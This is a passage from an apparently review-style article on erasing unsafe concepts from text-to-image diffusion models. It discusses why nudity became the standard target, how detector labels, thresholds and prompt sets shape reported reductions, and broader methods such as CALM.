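| Violence | 43 | 37 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 32 | 22 |
| Sexual content | 35 | 16 | 17 |
| Shocking images | 52 | 41 | 16 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 29 | 22 |

Erasing "nudity" cut the figure for sexual content by more than half but lowered the figure for violence by only 6 points. The longer target did much better on violence and shocking images and only one point worse on sexual content. A stronger edit with "nudity" ($\eta = 10$) lowered the figure for violence to 26 percent, but at that strength ESD also damages pictures of ordinary objects.

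The field took up the one-word version, even though these results show that a broader target was available from the start and worked about as well against sexual content. The results don't settle which target was better overall, because the researchers' main comparison of image quality leaves out the 20-term version, which may have done more damage to harmless pictures.

### Why the word stayed

Nudity is often chosen as a target partly because people can usually tell from a picture alone whether a body is exposed. Judging whether a picture harasses someone may require knowing who that person is and why somebody made the picture.

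NudeNet, a nudity detector available since 2019, also made nudity easy to count, because a researcher can run it on thousands of pictures without looking at them. For self-harm or illegal activity, the early papers had only Q16, which flags harmful images but doesn't identify the category of harm.

The need to compare new methods with old ones then reinforced the choice of nudity. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) call Stable Diffusion 1.4 the standard model for such experiments and NudeNet the standard evaluator. They prefer a newer detector because NudeNet often misjudges synthetic images, but they also report NudeNet's results so that readers can compare their method with earlier ones. They compare methods only in settings where the older ones have published configurations or edited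 weights. To compare methods for erasing violence, a researcher would often have to configure and train the older ones first.

Robustness tests have also come to focus on sexual content. *OPSD-Erase* uses five prompt sets for sexual content, several of which come from research on attacks against erased models, but only I2P for the wider range of harms.

Nudity is also an interesting test because it is hard to erase. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* describes nudity as more abstract than a style or an object, because it depends on a combination of cues such as posture and the amount of bare skin. The researchers tried an older method that edits the text encoder. On 931 of the I2P prompts, it reduced the rate of nudity from 24.81 to 7.09 percent, but a score for how well ordinary pictures matched their captions fell from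 0.310 to 0.273. A more aggressive variant reduced the rate to 0.75 percent and the score to 0.187.

### How far the habit holds in 2026

Researchers generally know that unsafe content includes more than nudity. The 2025 survey by Xie and colleagues defines NSFW ("not safe for work") content as material unsuitable for general audiences, and gives nudity, graphic violence and hate symbols as examples. It also lists newer test sets with more categories. But its overview of what erasure methods remove, which also covers artistic styles, objects and celebrities, still uses nudity as the example of sensitive content.

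Many experiments from 2026 test nudity alongside artistic styles and other targets. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* compares methods on Stable Diffusion 3 by erasing nudity, Van Gogh, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). The researchers say these cover NSFW content, artistic style and objects, so nudity represents all NSFW content. *Empty SPACE* tests the erasure of artistic styles, celebrities and nudity, and compares its nudity results with those of eight earlier methods. According to *ForceForget* (2026), most erasure methods try to remove the general concept of nudity as completely as possible.

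The habit of targeting nudity has also carried over to newer generators. *TEA* (2026) includes examples of nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Kim and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL (a larger version of Stable Diffusion) and FLUX.1-dev. On FLUX.1-dev, the share of test prompts that produced nudity fell from 37 to 5.67 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only nudity on these three models, so the results don't show how well the method suppresses violence or hate.

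Some researchers have changed how they evaluate images while still targeting nudity. *CGCE* (2025) warns that NudeNet's fixed labels and confidence thresholds may not match what people consider unsafe, so it also uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to decide whether each picture is unsafe. This test is broader than NudeNet's check for exposed body parts, but the methods it was used to compare had been set up to remove only nudity.

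Some methods target more than nudity. *OPSD-Erase* has one version for sexual content and another for all seven I2P categories. The broader version needed only slightly more training prompts (2,360 instead of 2,000), and the researchers tested it on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Z-Image. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts violence, hate imagery and drug paraphernalia as unsafe alongside nudity, and criticizes the tendency to treat safety as a yes-or-no question. Broad targets are also common among methods that act during generation. *Keep It CALM* (2026) notes that many of these methods combine several unsafe categories into one reusable signal, although this creates other problems.

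The results for Z-Image suggest that nudity may now be a poor stand-in for the other unsafe categories. Before any edit, Q16 marked 4.4 percent of the model's pictures from sexual prompts as unsafe, the lowest of the seven categories, compared with 19.0 percent for hate and 20.4 percent for shocking images. The 4.4 percent could be too low, because Q16 is a general detector and may miss nudity that NudeNet would mark. Even so, a test limited to nudity would miss the categories in which Q16 found the most unsafe pictures.

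### The case for a narrow target

The main advantage of a narrow target is that other people can check claims about it, such as whether an image shows exposed body parts. Schramowski and colleagues call inappropriateness highly subjective, and two people can disagree about whether a painting is shocking without either being wrong. Kim and colleagues repeated their main comparison on nudity with three random seeds. On average, 2.56 percent of the test prompts still produced nudity with their method, compared with 6.33 percent for the strongest older one. The difference was statistically significant. Such a clear result would be much harder to get for "harm".

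However, the claim depends on the definition of "nudity", which varies between papers. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals. *Empty SPACE* also counts bellies, armpits and feet, which made up 68 of the 104 body regions that NudeNet marked in pictures from the unedited SDXL. Readers therefore need to check which labels each paper counts before comparing results.

Another advantage of a narrow target is that developers can build it into the weights they publish, whereas users of a downloaded model can switch off filters and safety guidance. Erasing nudity at least makes one kind of content harder to produce for anyone who uses the edited weights unchanged. The drawback is that the target stays fixed. Xie and colleagues point out that social standards change and that such edits are difficult to update.

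Researchers can also present erasure as one of several layers of protection. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* calls its edited text encoder a "safety patch" and recommends combining it with methods that edit the image network. On this view, a method doesn't have to address violence, because another layer can deal with it.

This defense works best for papers whose claims are no broader than their measurements. *Empty SPACE* presents erasure as a way to avoid explicit and copyrighted content and calls the relevant experiments "nudity erasure", so a reader has little reason to think that the edit also stops the model from generating images of a massacre.

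Gandikota and colleagues claimed much more for ESD, writing that removing a concept from the weights makes them "safe to distribute" and eliminates the need for filters on the finished pictures. That is hard to reconcile with treating erasure as one layer of protection, because a developer who took the advice would remove the filters, which are another layer. In the paper's appendix, the detectors still flagged 37 percent of the pictures from violent prompts after the edit. Some of these were probably false alarms, but the same detectors flagged only 24 percent when the target was the longer list.

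Other papers make the same shift from "nudity" to "safety". *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* includes a "safety misdirection vector". To obtain it, the researchers compare prompts that differ only in whether they mention nudity, such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment". They then subtract the difference from the encoded version of a prompt about nudity. The result is "safe" only in that it contains less nudity.

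Kim and colleagues are more careful, though their wording is still broad. They call nudity removal crucial for safe deployment, but they say only that their work contributes to the broader goal of AI safety, and they state the limits of their tests openly. They also trained one model to erase two concepts together, and the rate of nudity rose only from 2.67 to 3.67 percent. This suggests that a second target can be added without weakening nudity removal much, but the second concept was Van Gogh, so we can't tell whether the same would be true of violence.

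The argument about layers also requires the layers to cover different harms. When Kim and colleagues applied their method to a model already edited with an older method, MACE, the rate of nudity fell from 2.67 to 0.67 percent. Both edits targeted nudity, so the combination added no intended protection against anything else. Schramowski and colleagues recommended adding Stable Diffusion's own image filter in sensitive settings, such as applications for children. The filter checks for sexual content, and Safe Latent Diffusion's 20 terms also include violence. But if the filter is added to a model that has had only "nudity" erased, a children's app has two protections against sexual pictures and none designed to stop violent ones.

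## How does the measurement decide whether suppression succeeded?

Two early tests set the pattern for measuring suppression on the 4,703 I2P prompts. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures from each prompt. Their detectors marked 39 percent of the original model's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 9 percent of those made with Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues generated one picture per prompt and counted those with exposed body parts: 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 for version 2.0 and 134 after ESD.

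Version 2.0 looks about half as unsafe as version 1.4 by the count of exposed body parts, but not by Schramowski and colleagues' test. Their detectors marked 40 percent of its pictures as inappropriate, one percentage point more than for version 1.4. Filtering the training data lowered the figure for sexual prompts from 35 to 29 percent, but the figures for hate, harassment, violence and illegal activity rose slightly.

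Most scores based on NudeNet have this form:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{k \in K} s_k(x_i) > \tau\Big], \qquad \text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture made from prompt $i$, and $s_k(x_i)$ is the detector's confidence that label $k$ fits it. $K$ is the set of labels that the researchers count, and $\tau$ is the threshold that the confidence must exceed. $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so $r$ is the share of pictures with at least one counted label. The researchers choose the prompts, the detector, the counted labels and the threshold, and each choice can change $r$ even if the generator stays the same.

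### Which detections count

The ESD test counted nine of NudeNet's 16 labels, while the Safe Latent Diffusion test counted only exposed genitalia. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran several models on I2P and listed every exposed region that NudeNet found, which shows how much these rules differ. The columns below are for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, an earlier erasure method called Ablating Concepts, and the stronger version of their own ErasePro.

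| Exposed region | Original model | Ablating Concepts | ErasePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breast | 391 | 34 | 33 |
| Armpits | 330 | 111 | 45 |
| Belly | 202 | 47 | 44 |
| Feet | 129 | 67 | 19 |
| Male breast | 78 | 7 | 11 |
| Buttocks | 60 | 4 | 15 |
| Genitalia | 43 | 21 | 13 |
| Anus | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All regions** | **1,234** | **291** | **180** |
| **Without armpits, belly and feet** | **573** | **66** | **72** |

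The original model's total of 1,234 detections includes 330 armpits, and without them it is 904. Armpits, bellies and feet together make up more than half of the total, while genitalia account for 43. The table counts body regions, so one picture can add several detections, which is one reason the total is so much higher than the 796 pictures in the ESD test.

The choice of labels also affects which method looks better. With all nine labels, ErasePro does much better than Ablating Concepts, with 180 detections against 291. Without armpits, bellies and feet, ErasePro has 72 detections and Ablating Concepts has 66, a difference small enough to be chance.

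Researchers don't agree on whether removing bare feet is a success. Removing them improves the total in the table above, but Bui and colleagues describe keeping feet while removing more sensitive parts as an advantage of their method. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat the removal of ordinary body parts as a side effect. They score each method by taking the percentage by which it reduces breasts, genitalia and buttocks, and subtracting the percentage by which it reduces feet, armpits and bellies. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored best, at 12 points. The version of ESD meant for nudity scored −0.3, so it removed ordinary body parts at about the same rate as sexual ones.

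### One bikini under three rules

Suppose a generator draws a woman in a bikini standing on a beach with her arms raised. Three published rules treat the picture differently:

- **Exposed genitalia only.** NudeNet finds none, so the picture doesn't count as sexual under the rule in Schramowski and colleagues. Their other detector, Q16, could still mark it as inappropriate.
- **Any of nine exposed regions.** The belly, armpits and feet are all bare. If NudeNet detects any of them, the picture counts under the rule in Gandikota and colleagues. In a table of regions, it could add three or more.
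- **A question to a vision-language model.** Chen, Chen and colleagues ask such a model whether the picture shows something, filling in the terms "nudity, sex, seductive, genitalia". The picture counts if the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. A bikini isn't nudity, but the word "seductive" could tip the answer.

Suppression can produce this kind of picture, as Safe Latent Diffusion did at its medium setting. Suppose 100 prompts originally gave nude figures with breasts, genitals, belly and feet visible, and after suppression every figure wears a bikini. Even if the detector makes no mistakes, the measured reduction depends on the counting rule. The genitalia rule gives a reduction of 100 percent. Counting pictures with any of the nine regions gives 0 percent, because the bellies and feet are still bare. Counting each type of region once per picture gives 50 percent, because the total falls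 from 400 to 200.

### Where the threshold lies

If NudeNet's confidence score for the belly in the beach picture is 0.6, the belly counts at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Bui and colleagues published results at four thresholds for pictures generated from all the I2P prompts. The table gives the percentage of these pictures with at least one exposed body part. Adversarial preservation is an earlier method from the same group, and adaptive guided erasure is the method that searches for a good anchor during training.

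| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 13.84 | 9.27 | 4.74 | 1.68 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 6.87 | 3.42 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| ESD | 5.32 | 2.36 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial preservation | 3.64 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Adaptive guided erasure | 5.06 | 1.53 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Between the lowest and highest thresholds, the rate falls by a factor of 8 for Ablating Concepts and by a factor of 33 for Unified Concept Editing. For adaptive guided erasure, the number of pictures falls from about 238 to 2.

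The ranking of the methods also changes with the threshold. Bui and colleagues say that adaptive guided erasure leads consistently across thresholds, but adversarial preservation has the lowest rate at 0.3. ESD does better than Unified Concept Editing at 0.3 and 0.5, and very slightly worse at 0.7 and 0.8.

A low threshold finds more of the real nudity but also produces more false alarms. The developer of a children's app might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a nude, whereas a researcher comparing two methods might want only clear cases. To choose well, both would need to know how many of the detections between 0.3 and 0.8 are correct, which the rates alone don't show.

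### Which prompts the researchers use

Most I2P prompts don't lead to nudity, even with the original model. In the ESD test, that model produced nudity in 796 pictures, 17 percent of the total, so 83 percent would have passed. After ESD, about 97 percent passed. That is a large improvement, but "97 percent free of nudity" would sound much more impressive to a reader who didn't know the original figure was 83 percent.

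Some papers use all 4,703 prompts, while others use a selection of 142. Chance affects the smaller test more. If a model produces nudity for 20 percent of such prompts overall, a test with 142 of them will usually give a result between 13 and 27 percent. With 4,703 prompts, the usual range is 19 to 21 percent. A three-point difference between two methods can therefore be meaningful in the large test but could easily be due to chance in the small one.

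The wording of the test prompts can reverse the ranking of suppression methods. Chen, Chen and colleagues compared results on I2P with results on 150 prompts that an attack program had optimized to elicit nudity. The methods they tested included the negative prompt, a common technique that puts a description of unwanted content where classifier-free guidance normally uses an empty prompt, and AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. On I2P, the negative prompt reduced nudity by 83 percent and AdvUnlearn by 72 percent. On the optimized prompts, the negative prompt reduced it by 6 percent and AdvUnlearn by 92 percent.

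A developer worried about accidental nudity would probably care more about the first pair of numbers, and one expecting deliberate attacks would care more about the second, so an average of the two pairs would suit neither developer.

### How often the detectors are wrong

People in the United States provided the moral ratings behind Q16 by scoring a collection of pictures from 1 ("immoral") to 5 ("moral"). Schramowski and colleagues explain that Q16's training treated every picture with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate. The collection contains little explicit nudity, so Q16 is weak at recognizing pornography. The researchers therefore added NudeNet and counted a picture as inappropriate if either detector marked it. This catches more inappropriate pictures, but it also counts a harmless picture whenever either detector marks it by mistake.

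They put the false-alarm rate of the combined detectors at roughly 9 percent, the same as the result for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, and assumed that most of the pictures still marked at that setting were harmless. The following formula shows what this would mean. Let $p$ be the true share of inappropriate pictures, $s$ the share of those that the detectors catch, and $f$ the share of harmless pictures that they mark by mistake. The share that they mark in total is then

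$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If the detectors catch every inappropriate picture and $f$ is 0.09, the original model's measured 39 percent corresponds to a true share of 33 percent, and the 9 percent measured after suppression corresponds to a true share of zero. But if the detectors catch only 80 percent of the inappropriate pictures and $f$ is 0.05, the true shares are 45 and 5 percent. The measured 9 percent is therefore consistent both with a model that has stopped producing such pictures and with one that still produces them 5 percent of the time.

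False alarms also limit the score. If the detectors flag 9 percent of harmless pictures, even a perfect method could only lower the share of flagged pictures from 39 percent to 9, a reduction of 77 percent. Chen, Chen and colleagues, who used the vision-language model as their detector, measured a reduction of 92 percent on I2P for the same setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. They used a different list of target terms, but their result is consistent with many of the remaining 9 percent being false alarms.

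Errors have an even larger effect on worst-case scores. Schramowski and colleagues also estimated how bad the worst prompt in a random group would be. For groups of 200 prompts from the "shocking" category, nearly all the pictures from the worst prompt counted as inappropriate, even at the strongest setting. They attribute this largely to Q16's false alarms, since a larger group is more likely to include a prompt that confuses the detector. They used groups of 25 for their main results.

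People checked few of these numbers by hand. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that NudeNet often flags male genitalia where there are none, so they checked that label manually. They found that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion had removed all male genitalia and that version 2.0 had removed 60 percent. In the test by Chen, Wang and colleagues, NudeNet flagged 15 cases for the original model and 17 after ESD. Without the earlier check, a reader might conclude that ESD had failed on this label.

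Chen, Chen and colleagues carried out a much larger check. Three experts labeled 8,015 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, violence and horror, with the majority deciding each label. The prompts came from I2P and three other sets. The experts found nudity in 15.5 percent of the I2P pictures, or about 730, which is close to the 796 that NudeNet marked in the ESD test.

A detector and the experts can report similar totals and still disagree about individual pictures. On nudity, NudeNet's accuracy against the expert labels was 81.8 percent. But 84 percent of the labeled pictures contained no nudity, so a detector that labeled every picture "no nudity" would be 84 percent accurate on the full set. The share of real cases a detector finds is therefore more useful than its accuracy. One classifier built for unsafe images was right about horror 74 percent of the time but found only 16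 percent of the horror pictures. The vision-language model was right 89 percent of the time and found 95 percent of them.

The experts' labels also depend on a definition. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that people and detectors disagreed partly because their thresholds for unsafe content differed, and partly over pictures that were abstract, artistic or of poor quality. A human check can show whether a detector follows a particular definition, but someone still has to decide whether that definition is good.

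Changing the detector can also change the conclusion about a model. Chen, Wang and colleagues counted about 70 percent fewer exposed regions for Stable Diffusion 2.1 than for version 1.4. (Their entries for version 2.1 add up to 372, but the table gives the total as 317.) When Chen, Chen and colleagues compared the same two versions on I2P, their vision-language model found only 12 percent fewer pictures with nudity. Part of the gap may come from the word "seductive" in the question they gave that model, because filtering nudes out of the training data doesn't necessarily stop an image generator from drawing seductive poses.

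### Good scores from broken pictures

A program that returned a gray square for every prompt would achieve a 100 percent reduction under any of these rules. Real edits can move a generator in that direction, and *OPSD-Erase* documents a clear case on Z-Image, the newer flow model. The researchers adapted ESD to this model and used it to suppress all seven I2P categories. They compared it with their own method, using Q16 to detect unsafe pictures and other tests to measure how well each model handled harmless prompts.

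| Measure | Original Z-Image | Adapted ESD | OPSD-Erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures on I2P | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| GenEval (requested content present) | 61.21 | 14.48 | 55.23 |
| CLIP score (match between picture and prompt) | 28.51 | 20.74 | 27.81 |

The adapted ESD has by far the lowest unsafe rate. But its score on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects and properties specified in the prompt, fell to less than a quarter of its original value. A model that no longer follows prompts in general will also fail to follow harmful ones. The researchers conclude that "a collapsed generator does not constitute successful concept erasure".

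When the adapted version of ESD suppressed only sexual content in the same study, GenEval fell to 54.05, slightly above the 53.58 of another method tested, so the collapse isn't a general property of ESD. The unsafe rate alone would not have revealed the collapse under the broader edit.

Broken pictures may also have improved some scores in the evaluation by Chen, Chen and colleagues. On prompts optimized to elicit nudity, violence or horror, MACE reduced unsafe pictures by 85 percent, the third-best result, but it also had the worst scores for image quality and for the match between picture and prompt. The researchers attribute its resistance to attack to the way it learns from unsafe images. They may be right, but a model that has trouble following any prompt would also resist attacks, so the reduction alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

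### Thirteen methods on the same test

Published scores are hard to compare when each paper uses its own test setup. Chen, Chen and colleagues addressed this by running 13 methods through one procedure, counting different strengths or versions of a method separately. Every method had to suppress the same 14 terms in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including "nudity", "seductive", "corpse", "weapons" and "distorted face". Methods that learn from images received 600 images made with these terms. The researchers then generated images from the four prompt sets and counted an image as unsafe if the vision-language model found nudity, violence or horror in it.

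The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced unsafe pictures by 92 percent overall. The negative prompt and AdvUnlearn each reduced them by about 71 percent, MACE by 34 percent and Unified Concept Editing by 26 percent. The two versions of ESD reduced them by only 5 and 8 percent, and on prompts taken from the message board 4chan, both versions produced slightly more unsafe pictures than the unedited model.

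No method did well on everything. The version of ESD meant to erase nudity had the best image quality by one common measure, perhaps partly because it changed so little. AdvUnlearn resisted attacks well but took about ten hours of training to erase one concept, while most of the others took a few minutes. The researchers recommend methods that act during generation because they are flexible, except where users can change the code and switch them off.

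ESD's poor result is surprising because its developers reported 83 percent. The table below compares ESD results from four papers, all of which used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts from I2P.

| Source | Target | What the researchers counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | "nudity" | Pictures with an exposed body part (NudeNet) | 83% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | "nudity" | Exposed regions (NudeNet) | 74% |
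| Chen, Chen and colleagues | "nudity" | Pictures with nudity (vision-language model) | 72% |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | Four sexual terms | Pictures with nudity (vision-language model) | 64% |
| *OPSD-Erase* | Sexual content | Unsafe pictures (NudeNet) | 10% |
| *OPSD-Erase* | Seven I2P categories | Unsafe pictures from sexual prompts (Q16) | 70% |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | Fourteen terms | Pictures with nudity, violence or horror (vision-language model) | 6% |

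The first four results are reasonably close, so three groups using two kinds of detector agree that ESD removes most nudity when nudity is its target. The two results in *OPSD-Erase* are much further apart, with the unsafe rate falling from 34.69 to 31.15 percent in one test and from 54.5 to 16.4 percent in the other. The researchers took some of their comparison figures from the protocols of two earlier papers, which may explain part of the difference.

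The last row is harder to interpret. Chen, Chen and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers and suggest that ESD's settings must suit the concept. Yet the 20-term version of ESD had worked well in its developers' test. The two tests used different terms and detectors, and neither isolates the cause of the different results. The 6 percent is reliable for this list and these settings, but it doesn't establish that ESD fails with every long list.

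In the shared test, the question to the vision-language model uses the same terms that the methods had to suppress, so the test favors methods that respond well to those words. The researchers also left out politically and legally sensitive content because they considered it too difficult to detect and label reliably.

### Degrees instead of yes or no

All of these rates reduce each picture to a yes or a no, which *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* criticizes. Suppose suppression turns a gruesome picture that people would rate 1.2 into a mild one that they would rate 2.4. Both ratings are below the limit of 2.5 used for Q16's training labels, so a detector that followed the ratings perfectly would record no improvement. Yet a barely noticeable change from 2.4 to 2.6 would count as a complete success. Schramowski and colleagues saw something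 like the first case when Q16 kept flagging pictures from which their method had already removed much of the offending content.

A yes-or-no rule also applies the same limit to everyone. Schramowski and colleagues give their method four settings because, they say, a professional artist and a four-year-old have different requirements. Chen, Chen and colleagues recommend detectors with adjustable limits because people disagree about what counts as unsafe.

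Researchers have already used graded judgments for artistic styles. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist and one more picture, then asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Real works by the artist averaged 3.85, and works by a similar human artist averaged 3.16. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, and pictures made after ESD had erased the artist averaged 1.12. A yes-or-no test would have needed a cutoff in the narrow gap between 3.16 and 3.85. The averages for the real artist and the similar one also give the reader two reference points.

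Human ratings are slow to collect, and the 13 participants each gave about 170 answers for only five styles. Ratings also depend on who gives them, as Q16's American raters illustrate. For nudity, researchers can improve the measurement with less work by reporting results at several thresholds, as Bui and colleagues did, which requires no extra pictures.

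## Can one target cover many kinds of harm and spare harmless pictures?

A developer who wants to suppress more than nudity can add terms to the target, as Schramowski and colleagues did with their list of 20. A longer list should improve coverage, meaning how much harmful content the safety measure reaches, but it may reduce selectivity, meaning how far the measure leaves harmless content unchanged. For example, a generator that never drew people would have perfect coverage of nudity but almost no selectivity. Ignoring only the word "nude" would be very selective, but the generator would still turn the prompt "japanese body" into a nude.

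### How much space unsafe words take up

Several methods that act during generation rest on the assumption that all kinds of harmful content lie in one compact part of the text encoder's space. If so, a developer could find that part once and remove it from every prompt. *Keep It CALM* tests this assumption on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns each phrase into a vector of 768 numbers. For each of the seven I2P categories, the researchers had a language model write 30 unsafe words or short phrases, such as "bullying" for harassment and "smuggling" for illegal activity, and 30 harmless counterparts. They then found the few directions that capture most of the variation among each category's 30 unsafe vectors. These directions form the category's subspace.

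If all the categories had something unsafe in common, their subspaces should overlap. The researchers measured overlap on a scale from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for identical subspaces. Pairs of unsafe categories averaged 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. Two random subspaces with eight directions each would overlap by about 0.010. The unsafe categories therefore have a little more in common than chance would produce, but much less than the groups of dog breeds do.

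The researchers also tested what happens when a developer forgets a category. They built a subspace from six categories and measured how well it covered the seventh. A subspace's coverage of a phrase is the share of the squared length of the phrase's vector that lies inside it. If the subspace is the horizontal axis and the vector is (3, 4), the coverage is 9/25, or 0.36. The held-out transfer for category $c$ is the ratio

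$$\text{HTR}(c) = \frac{\text{average coverage of the terms in } c}{\text{average coverage of the terms in the other six categories}}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the subspace covers the forgotten category as fully as the six used to build it. The ratios were well below 1, and adding more directions to the subspace did not close the gap. Part of this gap would appear with any words, because a subspace always fits the terms used to build it better than new ones. Even so, a developer who lists six kinds of harm can't count on the subspace to cover a seventh.

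The alternative is to list everything and remove a larger subspace. To see how large it would have to be, the researchers calculated the effective rank of the unsafe terms:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction $j$. The effective rank is 4 if four directions each hold a quarter of the variation, and about 1.2 if one holds 97 percent and the other three hold 1 percent each. A compact concept would have a low effective rank. The effective rank was about 22 for a single unsafe category and 187 for all seven together, which is almost a quarter of the encoder's 768 dimensions.

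Both figures are close to their ceilings, because 30 terms can't have an effective rank above 30 and 210 terms can't have one above 210. Nearly every term adds a direction of its own, so a longer list would probably have given an even higher number. (By the formula above, seven sets with an effective rank of 22 should give at most about 160 when pooled, so the researchers may have calculated the two figures in slightly different ways. A rank of 160 would still be far from compact.)

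Removing so many directions affects harmless words too. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones, such as "river" and "kitchen table". It recognized 94.5 percent of unsafe terms not seen in training. They also gave it 150 harmless terms from five areas that border on harm: combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. It flagged 27.0 percent of these as unsafe, compared with 3.4 percent of ordinary terms. The 27.0 percent figure combines all five areas, so the rate for medical terms alone could be higher or lower.

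Two words, "bleeding" and "skinning", are on both the unsafe and the harmless lists. "Bleeding" is listed as unsafe under self-harm and as harmless under medical emergencies. The encoder gives the word by itself a single vector, so no edit to that vector can be right for both uses. This overlap hardly affects the percentage, since it involves only two words out of 150.

The researchers removed the pooled unsafe subspace from the vectors of many words and compared each word's ten nearest neighbors before and after. The neighbors of unsafe words changed most, as intended, followed by those of harmless words that border on harm, and then those of ordinary words. Removing more directions did more damage to the bordering words and began to affect ordinary ones. The order was the same with two other text encoders.

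These measurements describe text vectors, not finished pictures. A word's vector can end up with new neighbors and still produce much the same image, and the image network can produce unsafe content from a prompt whose vectors look harmless. The results apply most directly to methods like SAFREE, which also edit text vectors. They are only suggestive for Safe Latent Diffusion, which works with noise predictions.

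### Moving a prompt toward a harmless match

*Keep It CALM* proposes keeping the 210 unsafe terms separate instead of merging them into one subspace. Each term stays paired with its harmless counterpart, so the method has a place to move a prompt to as well as something to move it away from. These are some of the pairs:

| Category | Unsafe term | Harmless match |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | shooting | photography |
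| Violence | riot | protest |
| Self-harm | overdose | medicine |
| Self-harm | depression | low mood |
| Shocking | autopsy | medical study |
| Sexual | nudity | portrait |

The method, CALM, first decides which categories are relevant to a prompt, a step called routing. For every pair of unsafe and harmless terms, it subtracts the prompt's similarity to the harmless term from its similarity to the unsafe one. If a prompt about a wedding shoot has a similarity of 0.6 to "shooting" and 0.7 to "photography", the result is −0.1, so this pair gives no reason to intervene. CALM combines the results within each category, giving most weight to the largest, and selects up to three categories with positive scores. If no category has a positive score, CALM passes the prompt through unchanged.

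For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between the unsafe terms and their matches. This gives a direction $q$ of length 1 that points from harmless to unsafe. It then checks every word vector $h$ in the prompt and, when one category is involved, replaces it with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \max\big(0,\; q \cdot h + 0.05\,\lVert h \rVert\big)\, q$$

Suppose $q$ is (1, 0), so the unsafe side is on the right. The word vector (3, 4) has length 5, and the expression in the parentheses is 3 + 0.25 = 3.25. CALM moves the vector to (−0.25, 4), just past the boundary on the harmless side. For (−3, 4), which is already on that side, the expression is negative, so CALM leaves the vector unchanged. An ordinary projection would have moved both vectors to (0, 4), even though the second was already harmless.

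Unsafe content can still emerge in the image network, so CALM makes a similar correction during the first 30 percent of the denoising steps. It compares the noise predictions for the unsafe terms with those for their matches and removes only the part of the prompt's contribution that points toward the unsafe predictions.

The researchers tested CALM on 379 I2P prompts and used a vision-language model to check every picture for each of the seven harms. The average unsafe rate fell from 0.378 with the original model to 0.159, the lowest of the methods they compared. When a different vision-language model checked the pictures, CALM still had the lowest average, but an extended version of Safe Latent Diffusion did about equally well. On another test with 20 kinds of harm, CALM reduced the rate from 0.320 to 0.115, while Safe-CLIP, a text encoder with its own safety training, reached 0.090. That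 difference is only five pictures, because the test had 200 per method, and Safe-CLIP had been trained on data from the same collection as the test.

There is less evidence for CALM's selectivity. On 10,000 everyday captions, its pictures matched the text almost as well as the original model's (0.309 compared with 0.312). But everyday captions rarely come near the boundary where the researchers had located the problem. For prompts that do, the researchers provide example pictures and measurements of text vectors, but don't report how many harmless pictures the method spoils.

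CALM also depends on its lists. A language model wrote them from one prompt per category, and nobody edited them. When the researchers had two other language models write new lists, CALM still strongly suppressed sexual content with both. All the lists used the same seven categories, however, so this doesn't show how CALM would handle a new category.

### When one safety term works against another

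Experiments on finished pictures support the idea that a single broad target is less effective than it seems. *When Safety Collides* tests Safe Latent Diffusion with different parts of its list of unwanted terms on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. The table shows the percentage of pictures marked as harmful, by NudeNet for the sexual prompts and by Q16 for the violent ones.

| Unwanted terms in use | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
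|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

The method nearly eliminated nudity from pictures generated from the sexual prompts when it used only the sexual terms, but almost half the pictures still contained nudity when it used all seven categories. The full list includes every sexual term, so the other terms must have weakened their effect.

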